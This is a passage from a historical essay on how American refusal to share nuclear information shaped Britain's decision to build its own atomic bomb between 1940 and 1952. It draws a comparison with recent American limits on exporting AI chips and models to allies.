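# How American refusal to share shaped the British and French bombs, and what it suggests for AI

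## The wartime partnership and the law that ended it, 1940–1946

Britain and the United States, with Canada as a junior partner, worked together on the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The United States ended that cooperation in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The act barred the sharing of nuclear information with any other country, including allies. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. France, which the United States had excluded earlier and for longer, tested one in February 1960.

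How much the American refusal contributed to either test has become a practical question again. American limits on artificial intelligence (AI) chips and models reached allied countries in 2025 and 2026, most sharply in a cutoff in June 2026, and could lead a refused ally to build its own. A refusal, or denial, is a leading state's decision to withhold a technology, its inputs or the finished product from another state. An independent program is a national effort that can make the weapon, or the model, without another state's permission.

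### What a first bomb required

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms in a chain reaction, in which each split frees neutrons that split more atoms. Very few substances can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. Bombs use either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are called fissile material. Making this material is the hardest part of building a bomb.

There are two ways to make the explosive material for an atomic bomb. The first is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent of the useful isotope, uranium-235, and the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical but slightly heavier. An enrichment plant separates the two by this small difference in weight, for example by pumping a uranium gas through a series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through a little faster. The second is to make plutonium. Neutrons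 in a reactor turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, and a chemical plant then dissolves the dangerously radioactive spent fuel and separates out the plutonium. Both methods require uranium ore, a great deal of steel and electricity, and engineers who have learned to run a kind of factory that did not exist before 1942.

A bomb also needs a design that brings the fissile material together fast enough for much of it to react before the explosion blows it apart. A state can know how to design a bomb years before it has the fissile material to build one. It also needs a means of delivering the bomb, which in the 1940s meant a heavy bomber.

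### Britain's lead, 1940–1941

In March 1940 two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would take. Physicists had until then thought it would take tons. Their answer, according to Lee (2022) in *Crucial?*, a study of Britain's part in the wartime project, was about one kilogram, a sphere 2.1 centimeters in radius. The true figure was tens of kilograms, which a factory might still produce. In the political half of their six-page memorandum, Frisch and Peierls warned that fallout would kill indiscriminately but argued that Britain should build the weapon in case Germany did.

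As enemy aliens, the two men had little access to government, so their head of department, Mark Oliphant, passed the paper upward. The paper led to a committee of senior scientists, code-named MAUD. In the summer of 1941 the committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible, though very costly, and might be ready by the end of 1943. By September Churchill and the chiefs of staff had accepted its advice to pursue the bomb with the highest priority. Brown points out in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that this made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. The British project took the code name Tube Alloys.

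American scientists had begun work on uranium and plutonium at several centers, but without the same urgency. According to Brown, Roosevelt's chief science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, first asked whether the work should go on at all. The MAUD report changed their minds. *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball, 2007) records that Roosevelt wrote to Churchill on 11 October 1941 proposing that they "correspond or converse" about the subject, and that Churchill agreed in December.

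The British agreed to talk but showed no enthusiasm for the joint project that Roosevelt had in mind. Brown attributes this to their feeling that they were ahead in the science and to imperial habits of mind that blinded them to how little they could afford. They also had a strategic reason. Shortly before the MAUD report appeared, Lord Cherwell, the Oxford physicist who was Churchill's most trusted adviser, had warned the prime minister that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbor, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy", and he would not press the Americans to take up the work. Some in Britain therefore wanted an independent bomb in 1941, before the Americans had refused Britain anything, and an account that starts with the McMahon Act leaves this out.

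### The cutoff of 1942–1943

Within a year the positions had reversed. The American effort grew into the Manhattan Project, which General Leslie Groves took over in September 1942, while Tube Alloys made no worthwhile progress. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, told Churchill that Britain could not build the plants for fissile material during the war. Brown reports that the country had neither the steel nor the skilled men for even a pilot separation plant. Anderson also saw that British research was "a dwindling asset" in bargaining with the Americans, because it lost value each month they worked on their own.

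In June 1942, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to share everything, but they put nothing on paper. Kimball observes that this allowed the Americans who ran the project to be, or pretend to be, ignorant of the policy.

On 14 December 1942 Conant wrote to Bush with the case for cutting Britain off from parts of the bomb project. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces the letter. Conant argued that allies' only reason to exchange military secrets was to help win the current war. Britain was not producing fissile material, so American knowledge of how to produce it would not help Britain fight. The British could continue in the parts of the work they were doing themselves, but would lose access to bomb design, reactors and plutonium, which Conant called "a strictly U.S. invention". He thought this would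 improve secrecy, but he expected some retaliation. Canada might stop supplying heavy water, a liquid useful in reactors, which he thought tolerable. It might also hold back uranium ore, which worried him more.

Conant had a point about secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, whom Wellerstein calls the most significant of the wartime atomic spies, later came to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, with the British delegation. But the Americans had other motives too. Wellerstein adds that Conant and Bush suspected the British of seeking postwar prestige and commercial gain. Kimball reports that Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, told the British ambassador that American officials who expected to go back to big business after the war wanted to keep control of the commercial uses of atomic energy.

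The British noticed at once, and on 16 February 1943 Churchill (1943) complained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)* that the War Department wanted to hear about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". The State Department's *List of papers* for that spring shows that he wrote to Hopkins about it three more times by 20 March, and that the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, asked again in April. Hopkins replied that an answer would come soon. Bush, whom Hopkins had consulted, defended what he called "the adopted policy" of giving information to people who needed it and could use it in the current war.

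When Churchill arrived in Washington in May 1943, he brought studies of whether Britain could build a bomb by itself. Kimball reads them as a way to put pressure on Roosevelt, and on Anderson's evidence they could not have been much more than that. The first American refusal therefore gave Britain a motive to build its own bomb, but Britain did not start a separate effort because it lacked the means. The same might not be true in peacetime, because Britain was then within range of German bombers and had committed its industry to other weapons. A government with the same grievance and some spare industrial capacity might have decided differently.

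### What Roosevelt and Churchill agreed

Roosevelt gave way, with obvious reluctance in Kimball's account, and on 19 August 1943 the two leaders signed an agreement at Quebec. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives the full text. Its terms were these:

- Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to third parties without the other's consent. This covered France too, although French physicists were working in the project's Montreal laboratory.
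- The President would specify the terms on which Britain shared in any postwar industrial or commercial advantages. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the President considered fair and just.
- A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would agree the program of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes.

The rules on sharing information were less generous than the phrase "full and effective collaboration" suggests. Members of the committee and their immediate advisers could discuss everything, and scientists could exchange ideas freely with colleagues who worked on the same part of the research. But the agreement left exchange on the design, construction and operation of large plants to "ad hoc arrangements". Groves used that wording to hold back the engineering knowledge that turned theory into fissile material,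 according to a passage from *Racing for the Bomb* that Robert Norris quotes in a comment beneath Wellerstein's essay.

A fair number of British scientists joined Los Alamos, but Groves kept them almost entirely out of Hanford, the site in Washington State that made the plutonium. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, visited it once. How much the British contributed is still disputed. Lee quotes the official American history, which judged their help "in no sense vital" and their engineering contribution "practically nil", whereas Wellerstein credits them with major contributions to making the bomb work. The pattern of access mattered more for what came later than the size of the contribution, because the British went home knowing a good deal about how to design a bomb and less about how to run the plants that would produce its fissile material.

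Churchill wanted the arrangement to last. In May 1944 he admitted to Cherwell that later generations might judge the Quebec terms "too confiding", but wrote that he had "no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us". That September, again at Hyde Park, he and Roosevelt initialed an aide-mémoire, a short written record of their conversation. It rejected telling the world about the bomb to bring it under international control, and said that the two countries might, after careful consideration, use the bomb against Japan. It also said that full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it.

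On paper this was what Britain needed, but Roosevelt told no one in his government about it. In a memorandum of 25 September, Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he was "much disturbed" that the President had apparently negotiated postwar relations without his American advisers. After Roosevelt's death in April 1945, the responsible officials had no authenticated text, and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had to ask London for a copy. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photostat that a trusted officer had flown out.

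Neither document bound Congress. Roosevelt made both undertakings in secret and never submitted either to the Senate, whose consent the American constitution requires for a treaty. UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) lists the Quebec Agreement as a bilateral treaty in force from the day of signature. In Washington it was an executive agreement, made on the President's own authority, and Congress did not learn of it until 1947. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the agreement. He may have been being polite, since it is hard to believe that a Congress alarmed about spies would have approved the consent clause, which amounted to a British veto over the American bomb.

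The agreement's wording was another weakness, because its stated purpose of finishing the bomb quickly "in the present War" lapsed when the war ended. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later summary by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, describes how the two sides tried to replace the agreement. On 16 November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a one-page statement of their desire for "full and effective cooperation". The talks to work out the details then ran into trouble. The Americans feared that the United Nations Charter would oblige them to register a new agreement publicly, just as negotiations on international control of atomic energy were beginning. Britain also announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and American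 officials were reluctant to help a country so exposed to attack.

The committee gave up in April 1946. Attlee appealed directly to Truman, arguing that Britain had given up its own wartime work voluntarily and was now entitled to American help. Truman answered that "full and effective cooperation" had meant only basic science. He said he had not understood it to cover designing and running plutonium plants, and that nobody had told him otherwise. So American cooperation on producing fissile material stopped in practice before Congress passed any law against it.

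### The McMahon Act

Congress took up atomic energy in the autumn of 1945 mainly to settle who at home should control it. A first bill, which the Army favored, failed because scientists and many legislators thought it left too much power with the military. In December McMahon introduced an alternative that provided for a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the early version reflected the scientists' wish for research and openness. Brown adds that it offered the prospect of some international exchange of scientific information. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and soon afterward of a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, who had passed secrets from the Montreal laboratory. Legislators then toughened the bill, changing the title of Section 10 from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information"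 and adding heavy penalties. The House passed its version by 265 votes to 79 in July, Truman signed the Act on 1 August, and it took effect on 1 January 1947.

The final text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), keeps traces of the earlier draft. Its opening section still lists among the law's purposes the reciprocal sharing of information on industrial uses, once safeguards against destructive use exist. But Section 10 allowed "no exchange of information with other nations" on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective and enforceable international safeguards were in place.

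The Act controlled bomb designs through a new legal category, restricted data, rather than by explicitly forbidding anyone to give them to an ally. Restricted data included all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using that material for power, except what the Commission chose to release. Anyone who passed it on "with intent to secure an advantage to any foreign nation" faced up to twenty years in prison, or up to ten if they only had reason to believe it would have that effect. "Any foreign nation" included Britain as well as the Soviet Union. The death penalty applied only if the person meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it.

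Other sections of the Act controlled materials, equipment and weapons. They made it a crime to export fissile material and barred the Commission from distributing any to a foreign government. Americans could not take part, "directly or indirectly", in producing it abroad. Exporting uranium or thorium ore required a license, as did transferring production plant or any device that ran on atomic energy. The Commission could not give a foreign government a license for such a device. The Act also made it unlawful to manufacture, transfer or acquire an atomic bomb without the Commission's authorization, although the President could direct the Commission to let the armed forces make or acquire weapons. The same section stated that none of its provisions permitted the export of a weapon.

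Section 8 allowed one exception. An international arrangement could override the Act if the parties made it after the Act became law and it was either a treaty the Senate had approved or an agreement "hereafter approved by the Congress". The Quebec Agreement and the Hyde Park aide-mémoire met neither condition. An American president who wanted to share nuclear weapons information with Britain now had to ask Congress first.

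### What a leader can withhold

Together, these provisions covered information, materials, equipment and the finished product, which is everything one state can withhold from another in this field. A leader need not withhold all of it. In 1943 Bush and Groves withheld information, while Britain and Canada had ore and heavy water to bargain with. The 1946 Act denied Britain information but not uranium ore. In July, the month before Truman signed it, American and British officials agreed to split all newly available ore equally, and by Arneson's account Britain was soon piling up far more than it could use.

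With AI, the dispute is about frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their day. The information behind them consists of know-how and model weights. Know-how is what researchers have learned about training such a model, including which methods fail. Weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Weights don't fit neatly into the nuclear scheme because they are both information and the finished product. Someone who steals a bomb design can do little with it without plutonium, but someone who steals weights needs only enough computers to run them.

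Those computers depend on advanced chips, the specialized processors that developers use to train and run frontier models. Chips are comparable to both nuclear materials and equipment. They are the scarce input, as fissile material was, but they are more like a reactor because their owner can keep using them for years, on one model after another, whether or not the seller approves.

Most customers use AI models through hosted access, meaning that the model stays on its developer's servers and the developer can switch it off. The nearest nuclear equivalent is an American bomb kept in American custody on an ally's airfield. It may protect the ally for decades, but Washington can remove it. Governments that want more than hosted access have adopted the term "sovereign AI" for state-backed efforts to keep AI infrastructure, models or their use under national control.

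## Why Britain decided to build its own bomb, 1945–1947

Clement Attlee's Labour government made the decisions that led to the British bomb between August 1945 and January 1947. Truman signed the McMahon Act about two-thirds of the way through that period, so we can test the familiar explanation that the Act drove Britain to build its own bomb by looking at which decisions came before it.

Ministers decided separately to do atomic research, to make plutonium and to develop a weapon, so the answer to why Britain built its own bomb depends on which decision one means. They made these decisions in two small committees, GEN 75 and GEN 163 (GEN was the Cabinet Office's prefix for temporary committees). *Chronology*, the timeline in the historian Peter Hennessy's collection of cabinet papers on the bomb, gives most of the dates.

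| Date | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 1945 | Attlee sends GEN 75 a memorandum on the atomic bomb | General policy |
| September–October 1945 | GEN 75 approves a research establishment and Attlee announces it | Research |
| 18 December 1945 | GEN 75 approves a reactor to make plutonium | Fissile material |
| 22 July 1946 | The cabinet's Defence Committee accepts military advice that Britain should have atomic weapons | Weapon, in principle |
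| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the McMahon Act | |
| 25 October 1946 | GEN 75 approves a uranium enrichment plant | Fissile material |
| 31 December 1946 | Lord Portal, head of atomic production, puts the question of weapons to ministers | Weapon |
| 8 January 1947 | GEN 163 approves research and development on weapons | Weapon |

### Attlee's first response

Attlee became prime minister on 26 July 1945 knowing very little about the bomb, although he had sat in Churchill's wartime cabinet. Hennessy explains in *The Nuclear Certificate* that Churchill had treated the project as the prime minister's own business and refused to tell even the ministers in charge of the armed services.

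On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Attlee set up a committee called GEN 75. Its first members included Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, and Sir Stafford Cripps, President of the Board of Trade. Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, joined soon after. The committee did not report to the full cabinet, and some ministers may not have known it existed.

Attlee wrote the committee's first paper himself, a memorandum dated 28 August. He argued that the bomb had made the existing idea of war obsolete and that governments now had to end war altogether. The National Archives' *‘Only a bold course can save civilisation’* takes its title from his conclusion. But he also wrote that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was "an atomic bomb on another great city". The paper did not settle whether Britain should own such a bomb. It contains arguments for both international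 control and deterrence, and Attlee later pursued both.

That autumn he gave more attention to control. He wrote to Truman in September and pressed for a meeting. Oxford University Press' *Clement Attlee and the bomb* (2015) describes the cabinet debate before Attlee left for Washington, in which Bevin argued that Britain had "everything to gain and little to lose" by letting the Soviet Union know how the bomb was made. Bevin took a harder line within about a week, and the cabinet backed Attlee's preference for keeping the practical details of bomb design from Moscow. Still, Bevin's earlier proposal shows that in October 1945 he did not yet see the Soviet Union as the enemy against whom Britain needed a bomb.

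### Research and plutonium, 1945

The plan for a research establishment came out of the wartime partnership. In November 1944 James Chadwick, John Cockcroft, Mark Oliphant, Rudolf Peierls and other scientists on the joint project met in Washington and drew up a proposal that they estimated would cost about £1.5 million. GEN 75 approved it in September 1945, and Attlee announced it to the House of Commons on 29 October. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, told the Americans about the plan openly. In the Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, he describes an establishment that would deal with "all aspects of atomic energy". The site was Harwell, a former airfield in Berkshire.

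Roitto (2015), in *Dissenting Visions*, a doctoral thesis on British atomic policy in 1945 and 1946, argues that historians have underrated the role of officials and how far earlier decisions bound Attlee's ministers. Harwell fits his argument well, since scientists had proposed it about eight months before Attlee took office.

Choosing how to make fissile material was harder. Scientists who had stayed in Britain wanted to enrich uranium, on which they had done much of the early work. Those who had been in America favored plutonium because each bomb needed less of it, even though the British had no experience of designing reactors on the scale required. Britain chose plutonium because a reactor and a chemical separation plant able to supply fifteen bombs a year would cost about £20 million, less than an enrichment plant of equal output. On 18 December 1945 GEN 75 authorized one reactor, to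 be built "with the highest urgency and importance", and put off a decision on a second because of the skilled labor and materials it would need.

*Chronology* places this reactor at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, where Britain eventually built it. But ministers cannot have chosen the site that day, because nearly five months later Portal could tell the Commonwealth prime ministers only that his staff had given the question "preliminary consideration".

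The December meeting did not formally decide to build a bomb. Ministers also expected atomic energy to help industry, and a reactor program served that purpose too. But in the same month, according to the National Archives, the Chiefs of Staff Committee estimated that Britain and Canada together could make 60 bombs a year by 1950, and that the Soviet Union could make 50 a year by 1953. In November, Churchill, now leading the opposition, had told the Commons that he took it as agreed that "we should make atomic bombs", and nobody contradicted him. *What's the Context?* (2022), an essay on the British government's history blog, quotes Hennessy's view that an "atomic bias" ran through all of GEN 75's discussions. Fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to make, so when the government approved a plutonium plant, it approved most of the work a bomb would require.

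Ministers took this step while they still expected American help. Truman had signed the statement promising "full and effective cooperation" a month earlier, and he did not explain how little he meant by it until April 1946. McMahon did not introduce his bill until December 1945. The British hoped for American help in building their own plants, never as a substitute for them. Attlee wrote in his 1946 protest to Truman that the British had "made it clear in the discussions" that they intended to build large plants of their own. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper extract from Truman's memoirs, reprints the protest.

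### Work in progress when the Act passed

By the spring of 1946 the program had a staff and a timetable. At the end of January, *British Research* (1946), an article in New Zealand's Grey River Argus, reported Attlee's announcement that Cockcroft would direct research and that Portal, the wartime head of the Royal Air Force, would run a separate organization to supply the material.

*Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* (1946) records the progress Portal reported to the Commonwealth prime ministers on 3 May. He had opened a production headquarters at Risley in Lancashire, and engineers were designing a factory at Springfields, near Preston, to turn ore into uranium metal. He expected the first metal at the end of 1947. The factory would then need about a year to make enough to start the reactor. Attlee told the same meeting that he was skeptical about control through international inspectors,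 and that Britain must go ahead in the meantime.

He also said he still hoped for a full exchange of information with the Americans, which was optimistic after Truman's reply in April. Three days after the London meeting, Acheson reported to Truman that Attlee had urged the Canadian prime minister to take a strong position on what "full and effective cooperation" meant (*Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, 1946).

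In July the Chiefs of Staff recommended that Britain acquire atomic bombs, and the cabinet's Defence Committee accepted the recommendation on the 22nd. Lord Tedder, the Chief of the Air Staff, submitted the formal request for a bomb on 9 August. He was following up the advice ministers had accepted in July rather than replying to the McMahon Act, which Truman had signed eight days earlier.

### October 1946 and the Union Jack

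Portal came to doubt the reactor plan he had inherited. The American plutonium reactors at Hanford were in serious trouble because neutrons were damaging the graphite inside them. When Portal visited the United States in May 1946, General Groves, who still ran the American project, told him that Britain should not build one. Scientists also wanted to make better use of scarce uranium by enriching what came out of a reactor. So Portal's organization proposed a gaseous diffusion plant, which would enrich uranium using porous barriers. It would cost £30–40 million over five years, up to twice the estimate for the plutonium plant.

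GEN 75 discussed the proposal on 25 October. Dalton and Cripps objected that the economic recovery could not bear the cost. Michael Perrin, Portal's deputy, who was there, remembered that the committee was about to reject the plant when Bevin arrived late. Bevin said he did not mind for himself, but he did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked to by an American secretary of state as James Byrnes had just talked to him. He said Britain had to have "this thing" whatever it cost, and "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The committee approved the plant.

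Perrin is the only source for this remark, the most famous in the history of the British bomb. He told the story on the BBC television program *Timewatch* on 29 September 1982, almost 36 years later. Hennessy confirms that the words are not in the GEN 75 minutes, but notes that the Cabinet Office wrote its minutes in an austere style, so the omission proves little.

Writers also disagree about which meeting Bevin made the remark at. *What's the Context?* opens its account of the decision of 8 January 1947 with it, and a footnote contrasts it with the "more measured" version of Bevin's views in that day's minutes. Hennessy places the remark in October, and he is almost certainly right. Perrin described an argument about cost in which Bevin overcame his colleagues' resistance. Dalton and Cripps objected to the cost in October, and neither attended the January meeting.

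The date matters because "this thing", in October, was an enrichment plant. Foot, reviewing Hennessy in the *Spectator*, attaches the remark to a decision that there would have to be a British bomb. That mistake is easy to make, since Bevin clearly had the weapon in mind and his talk of a flag suits a bomb better than a diffusion plant. But the ministers he was addressing had been about to refuse a second, more expensive way of making fissile material. They had approved the first, a plutonium reactor, ten months earlier, and Britain would still have had it if Bevin had stayed away.

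The January minutes give some support to Perrin's memory. They record, in the secretary's more sober wording, Bevin saying that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development". This is close to what Perrin remembered, though without the swearing or the mention of Byrnes, and it makes it believable that Bevin spoke in such terms in October. Perrin is the only source for the story that Bevin arrived late and turned the October meeting around.

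### January 1947

Portal's organization existed to produce fissile material, but no minister had yet authorized anyone to design the bomb that would use it. On 31 December 1946, Portal submitted a note asking for a decision. The *List of Documents and Illustrations* in Hennessy's collection gives the prime minister's files as the source of both this note and a brief on "Research on Atomic Weapons" that the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Edward Bridges, sent Attlee on 7 January.

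The next day Attlee convened a new committee, GEN 163, for its only meeting. The others present were Bevin, Herbert Morrison (Lord President), A. V. Alexander (Minister of Defence), Lord Addison (responsible for relations with the Dominions) and John Wilmot (Minister of Supply). They agreed "that research and development work on atomic weapons should be undertaken" under conditions of special secrecy. They also accepted Portal's suggestion that William Penney, a British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, should lead the work. The secrecy was strict enough that Penney, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, did not hear of the decision until May.

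Dalton and Cripps, who had opposed the enrichment plant, were absent when ministers made the January decision. *What's the Context?* calls it "no coincidence" that the spending ministers were missing. Their absence spared Attlee an argument, but it probably did not change the result. They had already lost the dispute over the plant in October, and GEN 75 had approved the reactor the December before that. The same essay describes the January decision as committing resources that Britain could not afford, but ministers had already approved plants estimated to cost £50–60 million in total.

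A few people argued that Britain should not have a bomb. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who advised the government, made the case to GEN 75 in a forceful paper. The Foreign Office dismissed his ideas as "dangerous and misleading rubbish". The ministers who resisted in the decisive meetings objected to the cost.

### What the Act can and cannot explain

The Act came too late to have caused the decisions to do research or make plutonium, though a history that starts with the Act can suggest that it did. *Stalking Horses*, an article on British civil nuclear culture, moves from the passage of the Act to British scientists returning home and GEN 75 "simultaneously" demanding a full industrial and military program. GEN 75 had approved the reactor more than seven months before the Act passed.

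The evidence from the summer of 1946 is less clear. The Defence Committee accepted the military's advice ten days before Truman signed the bill, but the Americans had refused to share more than three months earlier, and the bill was so nearly through Congress that ministers could expect it to become law. The timing is therefore weak evidence of whether American refusal influenced them.

The two later decisions both followed the Act, so it may have influenced them. The enrichment plant, however, began with Portal's technical worries in the spring. If Perrin remembered correctly, American behavior did decide the matter in the end, but Bevin was angry about the way Byrnes had spoken to him, and Perrin did not mention the Act. The January decision formally approved what ministers and the military had assumed for over a year.

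In 1941, before any American refusal, Lord Cherwell had argued against depending on an American plant. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, judged that the idea of an independent deterrent was "already well entrenched" during the war. American refusal before the Act may still have influenced the decision. The cutoff of 1942–1943 had taught the British that American cooperation could stop without warning, and a government that remembered this might well have insisted on its own plants in 1945, whatever Truman had just signed. No cabinet paper could rule that out.

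The Act did change the kind of program Britain would have. Until 1946 Attlee's government was trying to get a bomb through cooperation, as Roitto stresses, and would have built British plants with American engineering advice. The Act ruled this out, so Britain had to work out for itself much that the Americans already knew. British scientists still in the United States lost access even to papers they had recently written. Under a less restrictive law, Britain would probably have had a bomb sooner and depended more on American help to build it.

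### The motives on record

Bevin was not the only one who resented the refusal. On 27 November 1946 Attlee wrote to Bevin in New York that Britain should not let the Americans think "that we cannot get on without them; for we can", and that it would do so if necessary. American officials had argued that a nuclear plant in Britain would be insecure, but Attlee insisted that its location was for the British government to decide. *Stalking Horses* cites an official objection that building the plutonium reactor overseas might "lend colour to the American suggestion" that a plant in Britain would be vulnerable.

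Fear of the Soviet Union grew during these months but became a reason for building the bomb only late. *What's the Context?* notes that even in January 1947 East–West tension had not yet become open hostility. Military planners were looking further ahead. In July 1946 a committee under the government scientist Sir Henry Tizard estimated that between 30 and 120 accurately delivered Soviet bombs would cause Britain to collapse without an invasion. The Chiefs of Staff did not expect the Soviet Union to be making bombs on that scale until the early 1950s. But a British weapon would take at least five years, so ministers who wanted one by then had to start before the threat appeared.

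Britain also had no American security guarantee, meaning a stronger state's promise to defend an ally, and the North Atlantic alliance was more than two years away. Gowing concluded that Britain had to make its own bomb if it wanted "to be sure of being covered by an atomic deterrent". The lack of a guarantee explains the whole sequence of decisions better than the Act does, because Britain lacked one in both December 1945 and January 1947.

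Hennessy puts more weight on status. He thinks the bomb has been at least as much a political weapon as a military one ever since Attlee's government decided to build it without American help. The timing fits this explanation equally well, since Britain's leaders thought of it as a great power throughout. Quinlan, who had been the senior official at the Ministry of Defence, also lists prestige, a seat at the top table and influence in Washington among the motives in his *Introduction* to the same collection. But he finds "scarcely any trace" in the papers of the view, which he associates with de Gaulle, that a great nation should not trust its survival to anyone else. He allows one exception, Bevin's remark about the flag. Attlee's message of November 1946 is nearly another, although Attlee was writing about how to handle the Americans and had not given up on them.

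Ministers hoped that a British program would win back American cooperation. According to *Stalking Horses*, GEN 75 wanted one partly to prove Britain's military worth to Washington. Britain had little else to offer. On 2 January 1947, six days before GEN 163 met, Bevin told the cabinet about his difficulties abroad, saying he had "nothing to bargain with – no credits, coal or goods" (cabinet notebook, The National Archives, *Cabinet Minutes*, 1947). He was not talking about the bomb, but a foreign secretary in that position had good reason to want something the Americans would take seriously. This motive is hard to separate from prestige.

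The cabinet papers alone cannot show whether Gowing's motive or Hennessy's mattered more, because both were present from the start and both favored building the bomb. The best evidence is that Britain still tested its bomb in 1952, three years after the North Atlantic Treaty weakened Gowing's motive by giving Britain an American guarantee. This favors Hennessy only somewhat, because by 1949 Britain had already spent heavily on the plants, and a promise to defend Britain still left the decision to use the bomb with an American president.

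## Building the British bomb, and American offers to limit it, 1947–1952

Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, almost five years and nine months after ministers approved work on the weapon. Plutonium production determined how long the work took. To make the plutonium, the engineer Christopher Hinton, working from Risley, built a uranium plant at Springfields, and two reactors and a chemical plant at Windscale. Penney's group worked on the bomb itself in the south. The Americans would not help Britain build the plants, but they wanted Britain's uranium, and in 1949 they tried to persuade Britain to build fewer plants or none.

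### The reactors at Windscale

Harwell started two research reactors first, the small GLEEP in August 1947 and the larger BEPO, which British staff had designed in Montreal, in July 1948. Hinton did not have time to wait and see how they behaved, so builders began work at Windscale in September 1947, ten months before BEPO ran. The workforce there grew to nearly 5,000.

The obvious model was Hanford, where the Americans cooled their reactors with river water. Water also absorbs some neutrons, so if the pumps failed and the water boiled away, more neutrons would split uranium and the reactor would speed up just as it lost its cooling. The Americans could accept this danger because Hanford stood in nearly empty country. Britain had no comparable space, so its engineers chose gas cooling. According to *Stalking Horses*, this greatly reduced the risk of an accident but released slightly more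 radioactivity into the air. The engineers then found that ordinary air would cool the reactor well enough if they put the uranium in metal cans with fins, which shed heat faster than the smooth American cans. This saved much time and money.

Engineers then called reactors "piles". Pile 1 started up in October 1950 and Pile 2 in June 1951. Each produced 180 megawatts of heat, all of which went up a chimney with the cooling air because plutonium was the only product anyone wanted.

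### The fire of 1957

On 10 October 1957 workers found that the core of Pile 1 was on fire. The accident rates 5 out of 7 on the international scale for nuclear events. One estimate puts eventual cancer deaths at about 100, though studies of actual cases suggest fewer.

One could blame the McMahon Act for the fire risk in Britain's graphite reactor. Neutrons knock the carbon atoms in graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy. Operators have to heat the graphite from time to time so that the atoms settle back gradually, or it may release the energy all at once. The Americans had years of experience with irradiated graphite and would not share most of what they had learned. On this account, the British built a reactor without knowing how its graphite would behave and blew air through it, which could feed a fire.

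The stored energy did surprise the British in 1952, when the graphite heated up unexpectedly, and the 1957 fire began during one of the deliberate heatings meant to prevent that. But American data would not have changed the reasons for choosing air cooling, which were the lack of an empty site and the savings in time and money. The Americans had themselves run an air-cooled graphite reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, since 1943. The British also had some warning. In 1946 Groves told Portal about the damaged graphite at Hanford, and in 1948 Cockcroft discussed safety systems and fire response at length with the American physicist Edward Teller.

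By 1957 the operators also had several years of their own experience. The official inquiry, which Penney chaired, found that they had applied a second heating too soon and too fast, and that their instruments did not show the hottest part of the core. The government was also pressing Windscale for material for a hydrogen bomb. The American refusal probably made the stored energy a surprise in 1952, but it explains much less about what went wrong in 1957.

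### Chemistry, labor and Canadian help

The British had more to rediscover in chemistry. Groves had kept them away from the plants that separated Hanford's plutonium, and Robert Spence, a chemist at Harwell, wrote with alarm that as early as 1942 the Americans had done work "which we have not even begun". *Stalking Horses* quotes his advice to drop all production schemes for five years and do research instead, so that Britain would make fewer costly mistakes. The government did not take this advice. Spence and his colleagues had worked out a separation process in Canada on tiny samples of plutonium, using an organic solvent to draw the metal out of dissolved fuel. Hinton's engineers had to scale this process up to a factory, which began work early in 1952, only months before the test.

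American reactor drawings would not have solved many of the problems that held the program back. Firms saw little profit in making specialist equipment that nobody else would buy. Officials blamed delays at Harwell on a rule that a British research station should use British goods. Junior scientists in the civil service often earned 30 percent less than those in industry, and secrecy kept them from publishing papers that would have built their reputations. Cockcroft complained that Imperial Chemical Industries was reserving large parts of university classes for itself.

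The British program was independent of the United States, but it depended on Canada. Harwell's staff used the reactor laboratory at Chalk River, Ontario, for several years because they had nothing equivalent at home. C. D. Howe, the Canadian minister responsible, complained that the British insisted on a program of their own but could carry it out only with a great deal of North American help. He called Canada's facilities "an experimental laboratory and designing establishment for the UK plant". Chadwick answered that Britain kept a considerable team at Chalk River to help the Canadians, even though it badly needed the men at home.

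### Penney's bomb

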